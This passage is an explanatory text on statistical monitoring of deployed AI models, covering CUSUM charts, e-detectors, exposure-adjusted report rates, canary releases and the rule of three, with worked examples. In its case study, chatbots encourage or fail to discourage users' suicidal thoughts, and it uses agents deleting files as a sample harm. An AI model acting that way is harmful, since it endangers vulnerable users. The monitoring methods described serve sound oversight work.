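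Making false alarms rarer adds little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length. Raising the guaranteed average run length from 1,000 days to 10,000 adds 2.3 to the threshold and about one day to the delay. Small increases in harm take much longer to detect than large ones. A 25% increase provides 0.58 points of information a day, about a quarter as much as a 50% increase, and takes 12 days to detect with a CUSUM designed for it. A 20% increase takes about 18 days.

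A CUSUM designed for a 50% increase would need roughly a month to detect a 20% one. If the developer cannot specify the size of the increase, they can estimate both the size and the start date from the data. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, reports that this version also achieves the shortest possible detection delay for large γ.

Computing that version in full takes more work every day, because the number of possible start dates keeps growing. This is a problem for engineers who monitor thousands of readings a second, but not for a developer with one count a day.

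### When the developer has no exact model of the counts

Errors in the baseline affect a CUSUM more than a short test because monitoring goes on for so long. If the true baseline in the example were 22 reports a day instead of 20, the average run length would fall from about 5,000 days to less than a year. If the baseline were right but the variance of the daily count were three times its mean, a false alarm would come every month or two.

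Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, developed a method that does not need an exact distribution. An e-detector is a running measure of evidence. If nothing has changed, its expected value whenever monitoring stops is at most the expected number of days monitored. (For an e-process the limit is 1.) Raising an alarm when the e-detector reaches b therefore gives an average run length of at least b, by the same reasoning as for the gamblers. To build an e-detector, the developer starts a new e-process every day and either adds them up, as in Shiryaev–Roberts, or takes the largest, as in a CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the developer cannot calculate an exact threshold, because at the same threshold it raises the alarm at least as early and has the same guarantee on average run length.

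Each day's bet only has to be fair or unfavourable while the model is sound. In the example, the developer could multiply each gambler's wealth by x/20, where x is the day's count. The average multiplier is at most 1 whenever the expected count is at most 20, however much the reports cluster within the day. Detection is slower with this bet, because at 30 reports a day the logarithm of the wealth grows by only about 0.39 a day, so detection takes about 18 days instead of three. A developer who knows from past data roughly how much the counts vary should use that knowledge. The guarantee fails if one bad day raises the next day's expected count above 20, as might happen when a screenshot circulates for a week.

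Shin and colleagues tried their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no game would end with a margin above 80 points, and looked for a change from an average margin of −1 or worse to one above +1. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, the method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

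The developer must still specify which baselines count as normal, and a wide range slows detection. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) gives a lower limit on the delay that depends on which acceptable baseline distribution is most similar to the faulty one. If the baseline in the example could be anything up to 23 reports a day, a day with 30 expected reports would provide 0.97 points of information instead of 2.16. The delay would rise from 3.2 days to about seven.

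*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, July 2026) removed the need to specify the baseline in advance. The method calculates a Shiryaev–Roberts total for every possible constant baseline and raises an alarm when the smallest total crosses the threshold. By then, no single baseline can plausibly explain the whole series. The method needs a long enough normal period before the change, and it cannot detect a fault that was present from the first day, because the faulty rate then looks like the baseline. A developer would still need to compare the new version with the old one to detect such a fault.

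### Early false alarms

An average run length of 1,000 days does not guarantee that false alarms are unlikely in the first few months. A developer could toss a coin on release day, raise an alarm at once if it lands heads, and otherwise raise one on day 1,999. The average run length would be exactly 1,000 days, but half of all sound models would set off an alarm on the first day.

In 2008, Yajun Mei made the general objection that a rule can have a long average run length and still carry a high risk of early false alarms. If there is any chance that a rule will never raise a false alarm, its average run length is infinite, however early the false alarms come in the remaining cases. Mei showed that this can happen when the baseline is drawn at random from several possibilities. *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"* (2008), a published response,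 supported the criticism and proposed limits on the probability of a false alarm within a short period. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) quotes a similar concern from 1985, Yashchin's remark that users typically want a 99% chance of no false alarm during a set period, such as a factory shift.

The objection is weaker for the standard methods. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that, when the threshold is high and the baseline is known, the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution. Its mean, the average run length, then determines the chance of a false alarm within any given period. With an average run length of 1,000 days, that chance is about 3% in the first 30 days and 31% in the first year.

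The average run length, which is the average number of measurements before a false alarm, has to be much longer than the period that matters if false alarms in that period are to be rare. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applied a change detector to blood tests from heart attack patients. An average run length of 180 measurements implied a 28% chance of a false alarm within the first 60, and reducing that chance to 5% required an average of about 1,203. Even with the longer average, the detector raised an alarm for 23% of the patients who survived. The paper attributes the excess to real but smaller changes in their potassium levels, although an inaccurate model of normal variation could have the same effect.

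Developers can also choose to accept a higher risk of early false alarms in exchange for faster detection. Some CUSUM users give the score a head start so that it responds faster at the beginning, when faults may be more likely. If the developer of the example service started the score at half the threshold after each update, a fault already present would take about half as long to detect. The chance of a false alarm soon after the update would rise by about one percentage point, which would barely change the average run length.

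Limiting the chance of a false alarm in every fixed period answers Mei's objection. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that any e-detector with threshold b has at most a t/b chance of a false alarm in the first t days. With a threshold of 1,000, the limit is 3% for the first 30 days and 0.1% for the first day, so the coin-tossing rule could not meet it. The ordinary CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts statistics are e-detectors when the baseline model is correct, so they also satisfy the limit.

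The period does not have to be fixed in advance. If sound models stay in service for 120 days on average, the chance of a false alarm before replacement is at most 12%, even if the developer relies partly on a model's reports to decide when to replace it. Ramdas also proved the converse, that any rule with this stronger property is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold. The developer can measure the period in exposure instead of days, which matters when use is growing.

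*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) examines how much these limits slow detection. Under broad conditions, the main term of the delay stays at ln(γ) divided by the information per day. The paper also shows why the average run length alone is too weak a requirement. In one constructed example, a rule meets that requirement and has a worst-case delay of at most two observations, even though the data contain no usable information about the change. No rule can detect such a change quickly once the fixed-period limits apply.

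A developer can also limit false alarms over the model's whole life, but the detection delay then grows slowly with the model's age. In the method that Shin and colleagues describe, the gamblers who arrive on successive days receive smaller and smaller stakes, which together never exceed one dollar. With an alarm at $20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%, as in Wald's test. With the stakes that Saha and Ramdas suggest, the delay formula gives 5.3 days for a 50% increase that begins on day 90 and 6.1 days for one that begins after a year, compared with 3.2 days for the CUSUM. In the example, the lifetime guarantee therefore adds two or three days of exposure to the fault, or 200 to 300 harms.

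## Growing use: telling more harm from more exposure

The rules described so far compare each day's reports with a fixed expectation, 20 a day in the example service. As use grows, reports rise and that expectation becomes too low. Suppose use grows by 3% a week while the risk per conversation stays the same. After about seven weeks, the service handles 12.3 million conversations a day and receives 24.7 reports, the level at which the CUSUM stops falling on an average day. From then on, the score tends to climb. By about the end of the eighth week, a false alarm is more likely than not. With constant use, the same chart would raise a false alarm about once every 5,000 days.

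ChatGPT grew nearly this fast in 2025. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, cite figures of 300 million weekly users in January and about 850 million in December, or growth of roughly 2.2% a week. At that pace, the example service would reach the break-even level in less than ten weeks.

Public counts of AI incidents have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). This 55% rise is not adjusted for the amount of AI use. ChatGPT's average number of weekly users was about 2.6 times as high in 2025 as in 2024, assuming steady growth within each year. If AI use as a whole grew as fast, incidents per user fell by about 40%. Even that fall would be weak evidence about safety on its own, because the database depends largely on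 press coverage.

### Adjusting the expected count

The remedy is to recalculate the expected count every day:

expected reports today = baseline rate × exposure today

If θ is the baseline rate per million conversations and n is the day's use in millions, the CUSUM becomes

new score = max(0, old score + x ln(r) − (r − 1)θn)

In the example, θ is 2 and r is 1.5, so each report adds 0.405 points and each million conversations subtracts exactly one. After ten weeks of growth, the service handles 13.4 million conversations a day, and a sound model produces about 27 reports. The unadjusted score would rise by 0.95 that day, whereas the adjusted score falls by 2.5. Wald's test and the MaxSPRT need the same change, so their expected total becomes the baseline rate multiplied by the number of conversations since release.

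Growth also shortens the time needed to detect a fault, because evidence accumulates faster. Each million conversations with the faulty model provides 0.216 points of information, so the score needs about 6.9/0.216 ≈ 32 million conversations to reach the threshold. This takes 3.2 days at 10 million conversations a day and 1.6 days at 20 million. The fault adds ten harms per million conversations, so about 320 additional harms occur before the alarm at either level of use.

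These estimates ignore overshoot, which matters more as the service grows. With one check a day, the average delay is about four days at the original level of use, or 40 million conversations. If use doubles and checks stay daily, the delay falls to about 2.3 days, or 46 million conversations. To get the full benefit of the extra data, the developer has to check twice as often.

### False alarms in a growing service

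False alarms become more frequent as use grows if the developer checks after a fixed number of conversations. With a check every 10 million conversations, a sound model triggers a false alarm about once every 5,000 checks, or 50 billion conversations, however fast use grows. But at 20 million conversations a day there are two checks a day, so the average run length falls to 2,500 days. After a year of 3% weekly growth, it is just over 1,000 days. The developer can keep the number of false alarms per day constant by adding ln(2) ≈ 0.7 to the threshold each time use doubles, which delays detection by about 3 million conversations.

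With one check a day, the average run length stays at 5,000 to 6,000 days when use doubles, so there are about half as many false alarms per conversation. Growth in use can change the run length much more when counts are small. In *Likelihood-Based EWMA Charts for Monitoring Poisson Count Data With Time-Varying Sample Sizes*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues simulated a CUSUM designed to detect a doubled rate. They chose its threshold for a constant 10 expected reports per check, which gave an average run length of 377 checks. When the expected count instead grew from about 5 to 28, the same threshold gave an average run length of 999 checks. The developer's alarm would then be stricter than intended and slower to detect a real increase in harm.

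Lowering the threshold to suit the expected growth makes early false alarms more common. When Zhou and colleagues did this to bring the average time before a false alarm back to 300 checks, 26% of sound runs raised one within the first 30 checks. If the risk of a false alarm were the same at every check, about 10% would.

### Why simpler schemes sometimes look faster

Epidemiologists faced this problem before AI developers did, because the population at risk of a disease also changes. The exposure-adjusted CUSUM above comes from Mei, Han and Tsui (2011), *Early Detection of a Change in Poisson Rate*. They showed that a family of schemes based on likelihood ratios is asymptotically optimal, meaning roughly that no rule can detect a change faster when false alarms must be extremely rare. In their simulations, however, two simpler methods were sometimes more efficient. One divides each day's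 reports by that day's exposure before calculating the score, so every day carries equal weight. The other keeps the adjusted CUSUM but multiplies its threshold by the current exposure.

Mei and colleagues attributed the surprising result to the conditions of the optimality theorem, and developed a second analysis that fitted their simulations better. Zhou and colleagues traced it to a weakness in both simple methods, which raise many of their false alarms early, while use is still low. On a launch day with 1 million conversations, the example model should produce 2 reports, but even a sound model produces 5 or more about 5% of the time. On a day with 10 million conversations, 5 reports per million would mean 50 reports instead of the expected 20, which practically never happens by chance. The equal-weight method gives both days the same score. The other method has a similar fault, because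 its threshold is lowest when use is lowest.

Zhou and colleagues set both methods to an average run length of about 300 checks. When the expected count grew from about 5 to 14, just over half of the runs with no fault raised a false alarm within 30 checks. When it grew to 28, 72% did. The average stayed near 300 only because the remaining runs were very long. A real fault cuts those long runs short, which makes the average delay look good, but many of the early alarms would have occurred without any fault. This is a practical case of the general objection to average run lengths that Mei made in 2008.

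If use shrinks, as it might when customers move to a newer model, the bias reverses. In simulations of shrinking use, neither method raised any false alarms in the first 30 checks, but both were slow to detect an early fault.

Other researchers kept the likelihood ratio and changed how much weight each day receives. *Weighted CUSUM procedures for surveillance of health events with varying population sizes* (Shu, Jiang and Tsui, 2010) simulated growing populations and found that a weighted CUSUM detected increases more efficiently than the conventional one, especially small increases. *Weighted CUSUM control charts for monitoring Poisson processes with varying sample sizes* (Jiang, Shu and Tsui, 2011) points out that changing exposure makes a CUSUM's performance suffer more when the real increase differs from the one it was designed to detect. For increases of unknown size, Zhao's *Temporal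 control chart methods for homogeneous and inhomogeneous poisson processes* found that an adaptive CUSUM generally did better than the weighted and conventional versions.

Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2013), in *CUSUM procedures for health care surveillance*, found that when the population changed, the ranking of methods also depended on the measure of performance. They recommended a measure based on probabilities instead of the average run length.

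### Setting the threshold after seeing the day's use

A developer rarely knows how fast use will grow, so a threshold based on a forecast may be wrong. Shen, Zou and colleagues (2013), in *Monitoring Poisson Count Data with Probability Control Limits*, avoid the forecast by calculating a new threshold at each check, once the exposure is known. The developer chooses a false-alarm probability for each check, such as 1 in 1,000, and then proceeds as follows:

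1. Simulate 50,000 sound models with the exposure actually observed that day, and calculate the monitoring score for each.
2. Set the threshold so that 1 in 1,000 of the simulated scores lies above it.
3. Compare the real score with this threshold. If there is no alarm, discard the simulated models that crossed it and continue from the rest the next day.

A sound model that has not yet triggered an alarm then has the same small chance of triggering one each day, however much its use changes. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the average run length is 1,000 days and false alarms do not cluster early on. The method works for a CUSUM as well as for the moving average in the original study, but it assumes that the baseline rate is correct.

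Zhou and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less computation. It uses exponentially weighted moving averages, in which recent days count most, of both reports and exposure. Dividing average reports by average exposure gives a current estimate of the report rate, and a likelihood ratio measures how far that estimate lies above the baseline. With one fixed threshold, the average run length stayed between 283 and 307 checks across five patterns of changing exposure, compared with 308 to 999 for the CUSUM. In growing populations, the moving average also detected increases of up to 40% slightly faster than the CUSUM.

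### When there is no baseline yet

An entirely new product has no previous version to supply a baseline rate. A self-starting chart instead estimates the rate from the product's own reports during monitoring. If the rate has not changed, each day's share of all reports should match its share of all exposure.

Suppose the service received 200 reports during its first ten days, at 10 million conversations a day. On the eleventh day, use doubles to 20 million conversations and 60 reports arrive. That day accounts for one-sixth of the total exposure, so if the report rate per conversation had not changed, it should have about 43 of the 260 reports. The chance of 60 or more would be about 0.5%. If the developer had known that the baseline was exactly 2 reports per million conversations, the expected number would have been 40 and the probability about 0.2%. Having only ten days of history therefore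 weakens the evidence, but the eleventh day is still suspicious.

*Self-starting monitoring scheme for Poisson count data with varying population sizes* (Shen, Tsui and colleagues, 2015) reviews earlier charts of this type. One by Quesenberry converts these probabilities into approximately normal scores, which works badly when the expected counts are small. Another, by Hawkins and Olwell, performs well but requires constant exposure. Shen and colleagues instead estimate the rate from all earlier days, measure how far each new count departs from it, and smooth the results with a moving average. They calculate each day's threshold by simulation, much as in the 2013 method, but use the estimated rate in place of the true one. In their simulations, false alarms stayed close to the intended level on average, even with only a few days of history.

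The main danger is that reports caused by a fault can raise the chart's estimated baseline and hide the fault. In the example, ten normal days followed by ten faulty ones would give 500 reports over 200 million conversations. The estimated baseline would then be 2.5 per million, and a fault that had raised reports by 50% would look like an increase of only 20%. A self-starting chart therefore has to detect a fault fairly quickly or may miss it. It also cannot show that a new product was unsafe from the first day.

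### Choosing the measure of use

All these methods need a measure of exposure, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. The table gives invented figures for the example service before and after it adds a feature that lets the model work as an agent on longer tasks. Monthly incident reports rise from 600 to 900.

| Measure of use | Before | After | Reports per unit before | Reports per unit after | Change in rate |
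|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million | 55 million | 12 per million | 16.4 per million | +36% |
| Agent hours | 1 million | 1.2 million | 0.60 per thousand | 0.75 per thousand | +25% |
| Conversations | 300 million | 450 million | 2 per million | 2 per million | None |
| Tokens (pieces of text processed) | 600 billion | 1,500 billion | 1 per billion | 0.6 per billion | −40% |

All four rates are arithmetically correct, but the right measure of use depends on the harm. For abusive replies, conversations or messages are a reasonable choice. For deleted files, the developer can use agent hours or, better, the number of actions that could delete a file. Counting users makes more sense for emotional dependence, which develops over many conversations with the same person. The developer can check the choice against past data by finding which measure kept the report rate most nearly constant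 while use of a sound model grew.

The fault itself should not be able to change the measure of exposure. An agent that gets stuck and repeats its work will use more hours and tokens. If it runs for twice as long and causes twice as much damage, the harm per hour stays the same. Dividing harm by the number of tasks that users assign would reveal the fault, because the harm per task would double.

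The choice of measure also affects broad claims about whether AI is becoming safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, compares how fast incidents and use grew between 2023 and 2025. Its incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures OpenAI and Anthropic published on matters such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. Its usage index combines users, messages, tokens and business spending. Incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350%, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by more than 80% in two years.

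The direction of the result does not depend on any single source. When Trout and colleagues left out one series at a time, the 2025 ratio was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. With two series left out, the ratio rose in only one of the 36 combinations, and that rise was partly due to incomplete data for 2023 in the remaining series.

The size of the fall is much less certain. Database incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91%, but spending is a poor measure of opportunities for harm. Token counts are also a poor measure, because newer reasoning models can use far more tokens for little extra benefit. In the only comparison that takes both figures from the same company, the ratio fell by only about 12%. OpenAI's content moderation figures grew 5.1 times between 2024 and 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8 times. Even this figure is hard to interpret, because a company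 that improves its detection tools will find more violations. Trout and colleagues regard their result as descriptive, and the incident index counts both harms and attempts that the companies stopped. The result is reasonable evidence that use grew faster than recorded incidents, but it can't be used as a baseline rate for any one model.

### Separating harm from exposure in public data

Mengesha and colleagues developed a method for outsiders who have to estimate both quantities. The analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The next step is to estimate total harm and total exposure in two periods. The changes in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure then lead to one of four classifications:

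- **Escalating:** the harm rate is rising and exposure is rising or steady.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is rising but the harm rate is falling or steady.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling but the harm rate is rising or steady.
- **Receding:** the harm rate is falling and exposure is falling or steady.

If the data cannot support a judgement, the trend is unclassifiable.

Their main case study concerns conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counted as a harm if the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's monitor, the team counted one harm in 2024 and four in 2025, with those four coming from three individual cases. Anyone relying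 on these counts would conclude that the harm rose at least fourfold.

The team's estimates, however, suggest that harm grew more slowly than exposure. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The team applied this share to estimated chatbot use and got about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The estimated number with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, and the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%. The team classified the trend as mitigating. When they allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, this classification had a weight of 59%, compared with 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating.

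The fall in the harm rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own tests. The team estimated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable responses in those tests, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Errors in the number of users therefore largely cancel out of the rate, but errors in the test results do not. OpenAI used deliberately difficult conversations, so the true harm rate was probably lower than 60% or 33%. The trend is still informative if ordinary conversations improved in the same proportion, although the team also had to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT.

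Total harm can rise even as the harm rate falls, as it did here, with an estimated 1.6 million additional harmful conversations. A rollback would be the wrong response if the earlier version had a higher harm rate. The developer could instead improve the safeguards or restrict the kind of use that causes the harm.

### A changing mix of users and tasks

The self-harm estimates treat all conversations alike, regardless of the user's age. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the prominent suicide cases involved teenagers, and that apps offering conversations with invented characters are popular with them. The average harm rate could fall while the rate among teenagers rose.

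A change in the mix of users or tasks can also trigger a false alarm, even when total use is constant. Suppose the example service handles 9 million ordinary chats a day, with 1 report per million, and 1 million agent tasks, with 11 reports per million. Together they produce the usual 20 reports a day. If a million conversations a day move from chat to agent tasks, the expected number rises to 8 × 1 + 2 × 11 = 30. This is the increase the developer fears, but neither kind of use has become riskier.

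A change in the mix of uses can also hide a fault. If chats grow to 19 million a day while agent tasks stay at 1 million, total use has doubled, and a developer who applies the overall baseline expects 40 reports. A model without a fault would produce only 30. If a fault doubles the report rate for agent tasks, the total becomes 19 + 22 = 41, so close to the expected 40 that the chart shows almost nothing unusual.

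The solution is to divide use into groups, or strata, and add up the expected reports:

expected reports = sum over groups of (baseline rate in the group × exposure in the group)

A CUSUM based on this total accounts for the changing mix, but it still combines all the reports, so a fault confined to one group can take longer to detect. With the original mix, a doubled report rate for agent tasks would raise the combined score by 2.6 points a day, and detection would take about 2.7 days. A separate chart for agent tasks, designed to detect a doubling, would gain 4.2 points a day. Detection would then take about 1.8 days, even with the threshold raised by ln(2) to allow for two charts. Separate charts become less useful with many small groups, because each group has few reports and each extra chart can raise false alarms.

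Hospitals have taken this adjustment down to individual cases. Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, tested it on 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. A surgeon who accepts sicker patients will have more deaths, so a statistical model first predicted each patient's risk of dying within 30 days. If the predicted risk is p and the hospital wants to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the score changes by

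outcome − ln(1 + p) / ln(2)

where the outcome is 1 for a death and 0 for survival. The death of a patient with a 1% risk adds 0.99 points, whereas the death of a patient with a 20% risk adds 0.74. Each survival lowers the score, and by more if the patient was at high risk.

The system flagged all five cases in which the state's own analysis had found a hospital's mortality unusually high for the year, and it raised one false alarm. It could have warned the hospitals much earlier. The public learned of the first such result at least two years after the hospital collected the data. But the study was retrospective, and five true cases are too few to show how reliable the method is.

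A developer could predict the chance of a report for each conversation in the same way, based on the product, language and subject. Because reports are rare, the calculation reduces to the earlier Poisson score, with the expected count equal to the sum of the predicted chances. These predictions should use only information fixed before the model replied. If a fault makes conversations longer and the predictions take length into account, the adjustment will hide some of the harm.

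The predictions also need updating as people find new uses for the AI model. Matheny and colleagues recalculated theirs every month from the previous 11 months of data. If a developer did the same after a fault began, the additional reports would gradually become part of the baseline, as with a self-starting chart. The developer can avoid this by keeping the risk model fixed until a review has ruled out a fault, but its predictions may then become less accurate. No risk model can account for a change in users that the developer hasn't measured, which is a reason to keep some users on the old version for comparison.

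## Comparing with users who stay on the old version

A developer who runs both versions at once does not have to predict the normal number of reports. In a canary release, a small random share of users receives the new version before everyone else. The users who stay on the old version over the same period are the concurrent control. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2022) explains the idea with an example that Abraham Wald gave in 1947. An experimenter tests whether a modified gun is more accurate than the original by repeatedly firing both at a target at the same moment. Wind changes the chance of a hit from one round to the next, but it affects both guns equally, so the experimenter can still compare their hits.

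### Why swings in traffic cancel

Let λ be the rate at which reports would arrive at some moment if everyone used the old version. A share ρ of use goes to the new version, which produces r times as many reports per conversation. Reports then arrive at a rate of ρrλ from the new version and (1 − ρ)λ from the old one, and the chance that the next report comes from the new version is

ρrλ / (ρrλ + (1 − ρ)λ) = ρr / (ρr + 1 − ρ)

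Because λ cancels, the chance that a report comes from the new version doesn't depend on how busy the service is. With an equal split and equal report rates, the chance is 1/2. If the new version raises the report rate by half, the chance is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. A press story that doubles users' willingness to report changes neither figure, as long as it affects both groups equally.

Lindon and Malek saw this in data from two versions of a streaming company's sign-up pages. When they assumed that each version had a constant sign-up rate, their successive estimates contradicted each other because the rates were drifting. The contradiction disappeared when they assumed only that the ratio between the two rates was constant. They could then identify the better version after about one week, while a conventional test required nine.

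The developer can now test which version each report comes from instead of how many reports arrive. If the feared increase in the incident rate is 50% and usage is split equally between the versions, each report from the new version multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each report from the old version multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. These multipliers average 1 when the versions are equally safe, so raising an alarm when the ratio reaches 20 limits the false-alarm probability to 5%, as in Wald's test.

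Lindon and Malek's sequential multinomial test does not require the developer to name an increase. It spreads the stake over all possible shares of reports, and it can compare more than two versions. With two versions, an equal split and an even spread of the stake, the evidence after a reports from the new version and b from the old one is

M = 2^(a+b) × a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

This is an e-process, so the developer can check it after every report. It also grows if the new version has unusually few reports, so the developer should act only when the new version has more than its share of reports. If users are split unequally between the versions, the test compares the reports with the intended shares instead of with 1/2. Lindon and Malek proved that any lasting departure from those shares will eventually trigger an alarm.

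### Three cases from streaming services

Lindon and Malek applied the test to a canary release at a streaming company. The company counted how often a title started playing after a user requested it. A bug in the new version affected about 60% of devices, and the test detected the shortfall in less than a second. The company stopped the release before the bug reached everyone.

Lindon and Kallus describe a case that is closer to incident reporting, because it depended on people complaining. A company rewrote part of its Android software to make playback faster and reduce errors, but the rewrite made playback crash. Customers who had received it began calling support about streaming problems far more often than the control group did. Lindon and Kallus used their own test, which detected the difference almost immediately at the 5% level. Their test gathers evidence at the same long-run rate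 as Lindon and Malek's and also gives a running estimate of each group's report rate, which a developer deciding on a rollback needs to judge how large the problem is.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, explain how Netflix uses such tests to stop a release. The company randomly assigns a small portion of its users to either the new version or a copy of the old one. A test then ends in one of two ways:

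- If the evidence shows that the new version is worse, the system alerts the developers, who can halt the release.
- If the evidence shows that any difference is smaller than a tolerance chosen beforehand, the new version passes.

The second rule is needed because a test that can only reject would usually run forever on a sound version. The test detected slower playback after about 65 seconds in one case and a fall in successful starts after 11 seconds in another. The company's earlier tests, which gave valid results only if developers ran them once, would have taken 30 minutes or longer. Developers often ran them repeatedly, which caused too many false alarms.

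These tests were fast because people press play very often. Lindon and colleagues note that decisions take longer when events are infrequent, as with a rarely used device. Their own method also assumes that the pattern of gaps between events stays constant during the test. For longer tests, they suggest the multinomial method, which remains valid when traffic changes.

### How long the comparison takes

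Incident reports are much rarer than play starts. If the example service splits its users equally and the new version has the feared fault, it receives about 15 reports a day from the new version and 10 from the old one. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises by 15 × 0.182 − 10 × 0.223 ≈ 0.50 a day, so it reaches the 5% threshold of 3.0 in about six days. If the developer knew the baseline exactly, reports from the new version alone would provide enough evidence in 2.8 days. The comparison takes longer because the old version's reports also vary by chance.

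Detection takes longer still when the test doesn't specify the size of the increase in advance. After six days of the fault with average numbers of reports, 90 from the new version and 60 from the old one, the evidence in the test designed for a 50% increase has reached the threshold of 20. In the multinomial test with an even spread, it has reached only 2, and it takes about 11 days in total to reach the threshold.

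A smaller canary exposes fewer people each day but takes much longer to detect an increase. The table uses tests designed for the increase in question, ignores overshoot and assumes that users report one harm in ten.

| Share of use on the new version | Days to detect a 50% increase | Additional harms by then | Days to detect a fivefold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 140 | 140 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 29 | 150 | 0.8 |
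| 10% | 16 | 160 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 6 | 300 | 0.2 |

With a 1% canary, the control group is so large that the developer practically knows the baseline. The test is slow only because the new version handles 100,000 conversations a day and the developer needs about 14 million to detect a 50% increase. A full release with a known baseline would need the same number but would reach it in 1.4 days. The small canary therefore mostly spreads the 140 additional harms over 140 days rather than preventing them. Its main advantage is that it can reveal severe faults within days, while 99% of users are still on the old version.

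Developers commonly allow far less time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to release a changed prompt to 5–10% of traffic and watch it for 24 to 48 hours. That may be enough for response times, error rates and user ratings, which produce plenty of data. But in the example, a 10% canary would detect a change within two days on average only if the change multiplied incident reports by about 2.6.

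Approving a sound version also takes time. If users are split equally between the two versions, a new version that is 50% worse would account for 60% of reports. To show that the new version is not that much worse, the developer can run the test in reverse, starting from the assumption that its share is 60%. With the same 5% risk of error, this takes about seven days.

A developer can sometimes decide sooner by using data from before the release. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes a streaming test in which measurements from before and after the release had a correlation of about 0.7, so adjusting for the earlier measurements would remove about half of the chance variation (0.7² = 0.49). The gain would probably be smaller for incident reports, because most users have never filed one.

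### Enlarging the canary in stages

Developers usually start with a small canary and enlarge it as evidence accumulates. *SQR* (2018) uses a sequential test to decide whether the risk is low enough for the next stage. If a developer instead checked an ordinary estimate continuously and enlarged the canary as soon as the estimate looked safe, a bad version would be more likely to pass by chance.

Other methods set a budget for total harm. In *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), the developer moves users to the new version as quickly as possible, up to half of all users, while keeping the probability of exceeding the budget below a chosen limit. The target is half because an equal split gives the most informative comparison. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) also stops its automatic increases at 50%, and the developer uses a separate calculation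 to determine when to move to 100% in one step.

The budget has to be large enough for the test to work. If the developer of the example service allowed 100 additional harms, a version with the feared fault would reach that limit after 10 million conversations, before even the canary with the fewest expected harms in the table was likely to detect it. Under the 2019 framework, the budget should cover the losses expected while the test gathers enough data to detect the smallest increase of interest. In the example, that would be at least 140 harms, and a developer who finds this unacceptable needs a different safeguard.

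Caution also delays good updates. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that retrains a prediction model when its data change and puts every retrained model through a canary. The paper's score counts correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the retraining penalty was lowest, removing the canary, and with it the possibility of a rollback, improved the score on 11 of 13 data streams. This score is a reasonable guide for a model whose errors are all equally minor, but a rare and severe harm would barely affect it.

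### The rule of three

If a canary ends with no harms in n uses, the harm rate could still be above zero, but we can say with 95% confidence that it is below about 3/n. If each use has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np = ln(20) ≈ 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule when some were claiming that their operations had no complications.

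In two days, a 1% canary of the example service handles 200,000 conversations. If no harm occurs, the developer can conclude that the harm rate is below 15 per million. But the developer sees only reports. If users report one harm in ten and the developer receives no reports, it can conclude only that the rate is below 150 per million, which is more than seven times the service's normal rate.

Small canaries therefore catch frequent faults but miss rare, severe ones. A fault that harms one conversation in 1,000 would harm about 200 conversations and lead to about 20 reports in those two days. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only a 2% chance of appearing in the canary, and the same problem of scale limits tests before release.

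*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many clean trials a cautious regulator would need. The regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator then needs 915 clean trials if the harm occurs once in 100 uses, 9,204 if it occurs once in 1,000, and 92,097 if it occurs once in 10,000, which is about three times what the rule of three gives.

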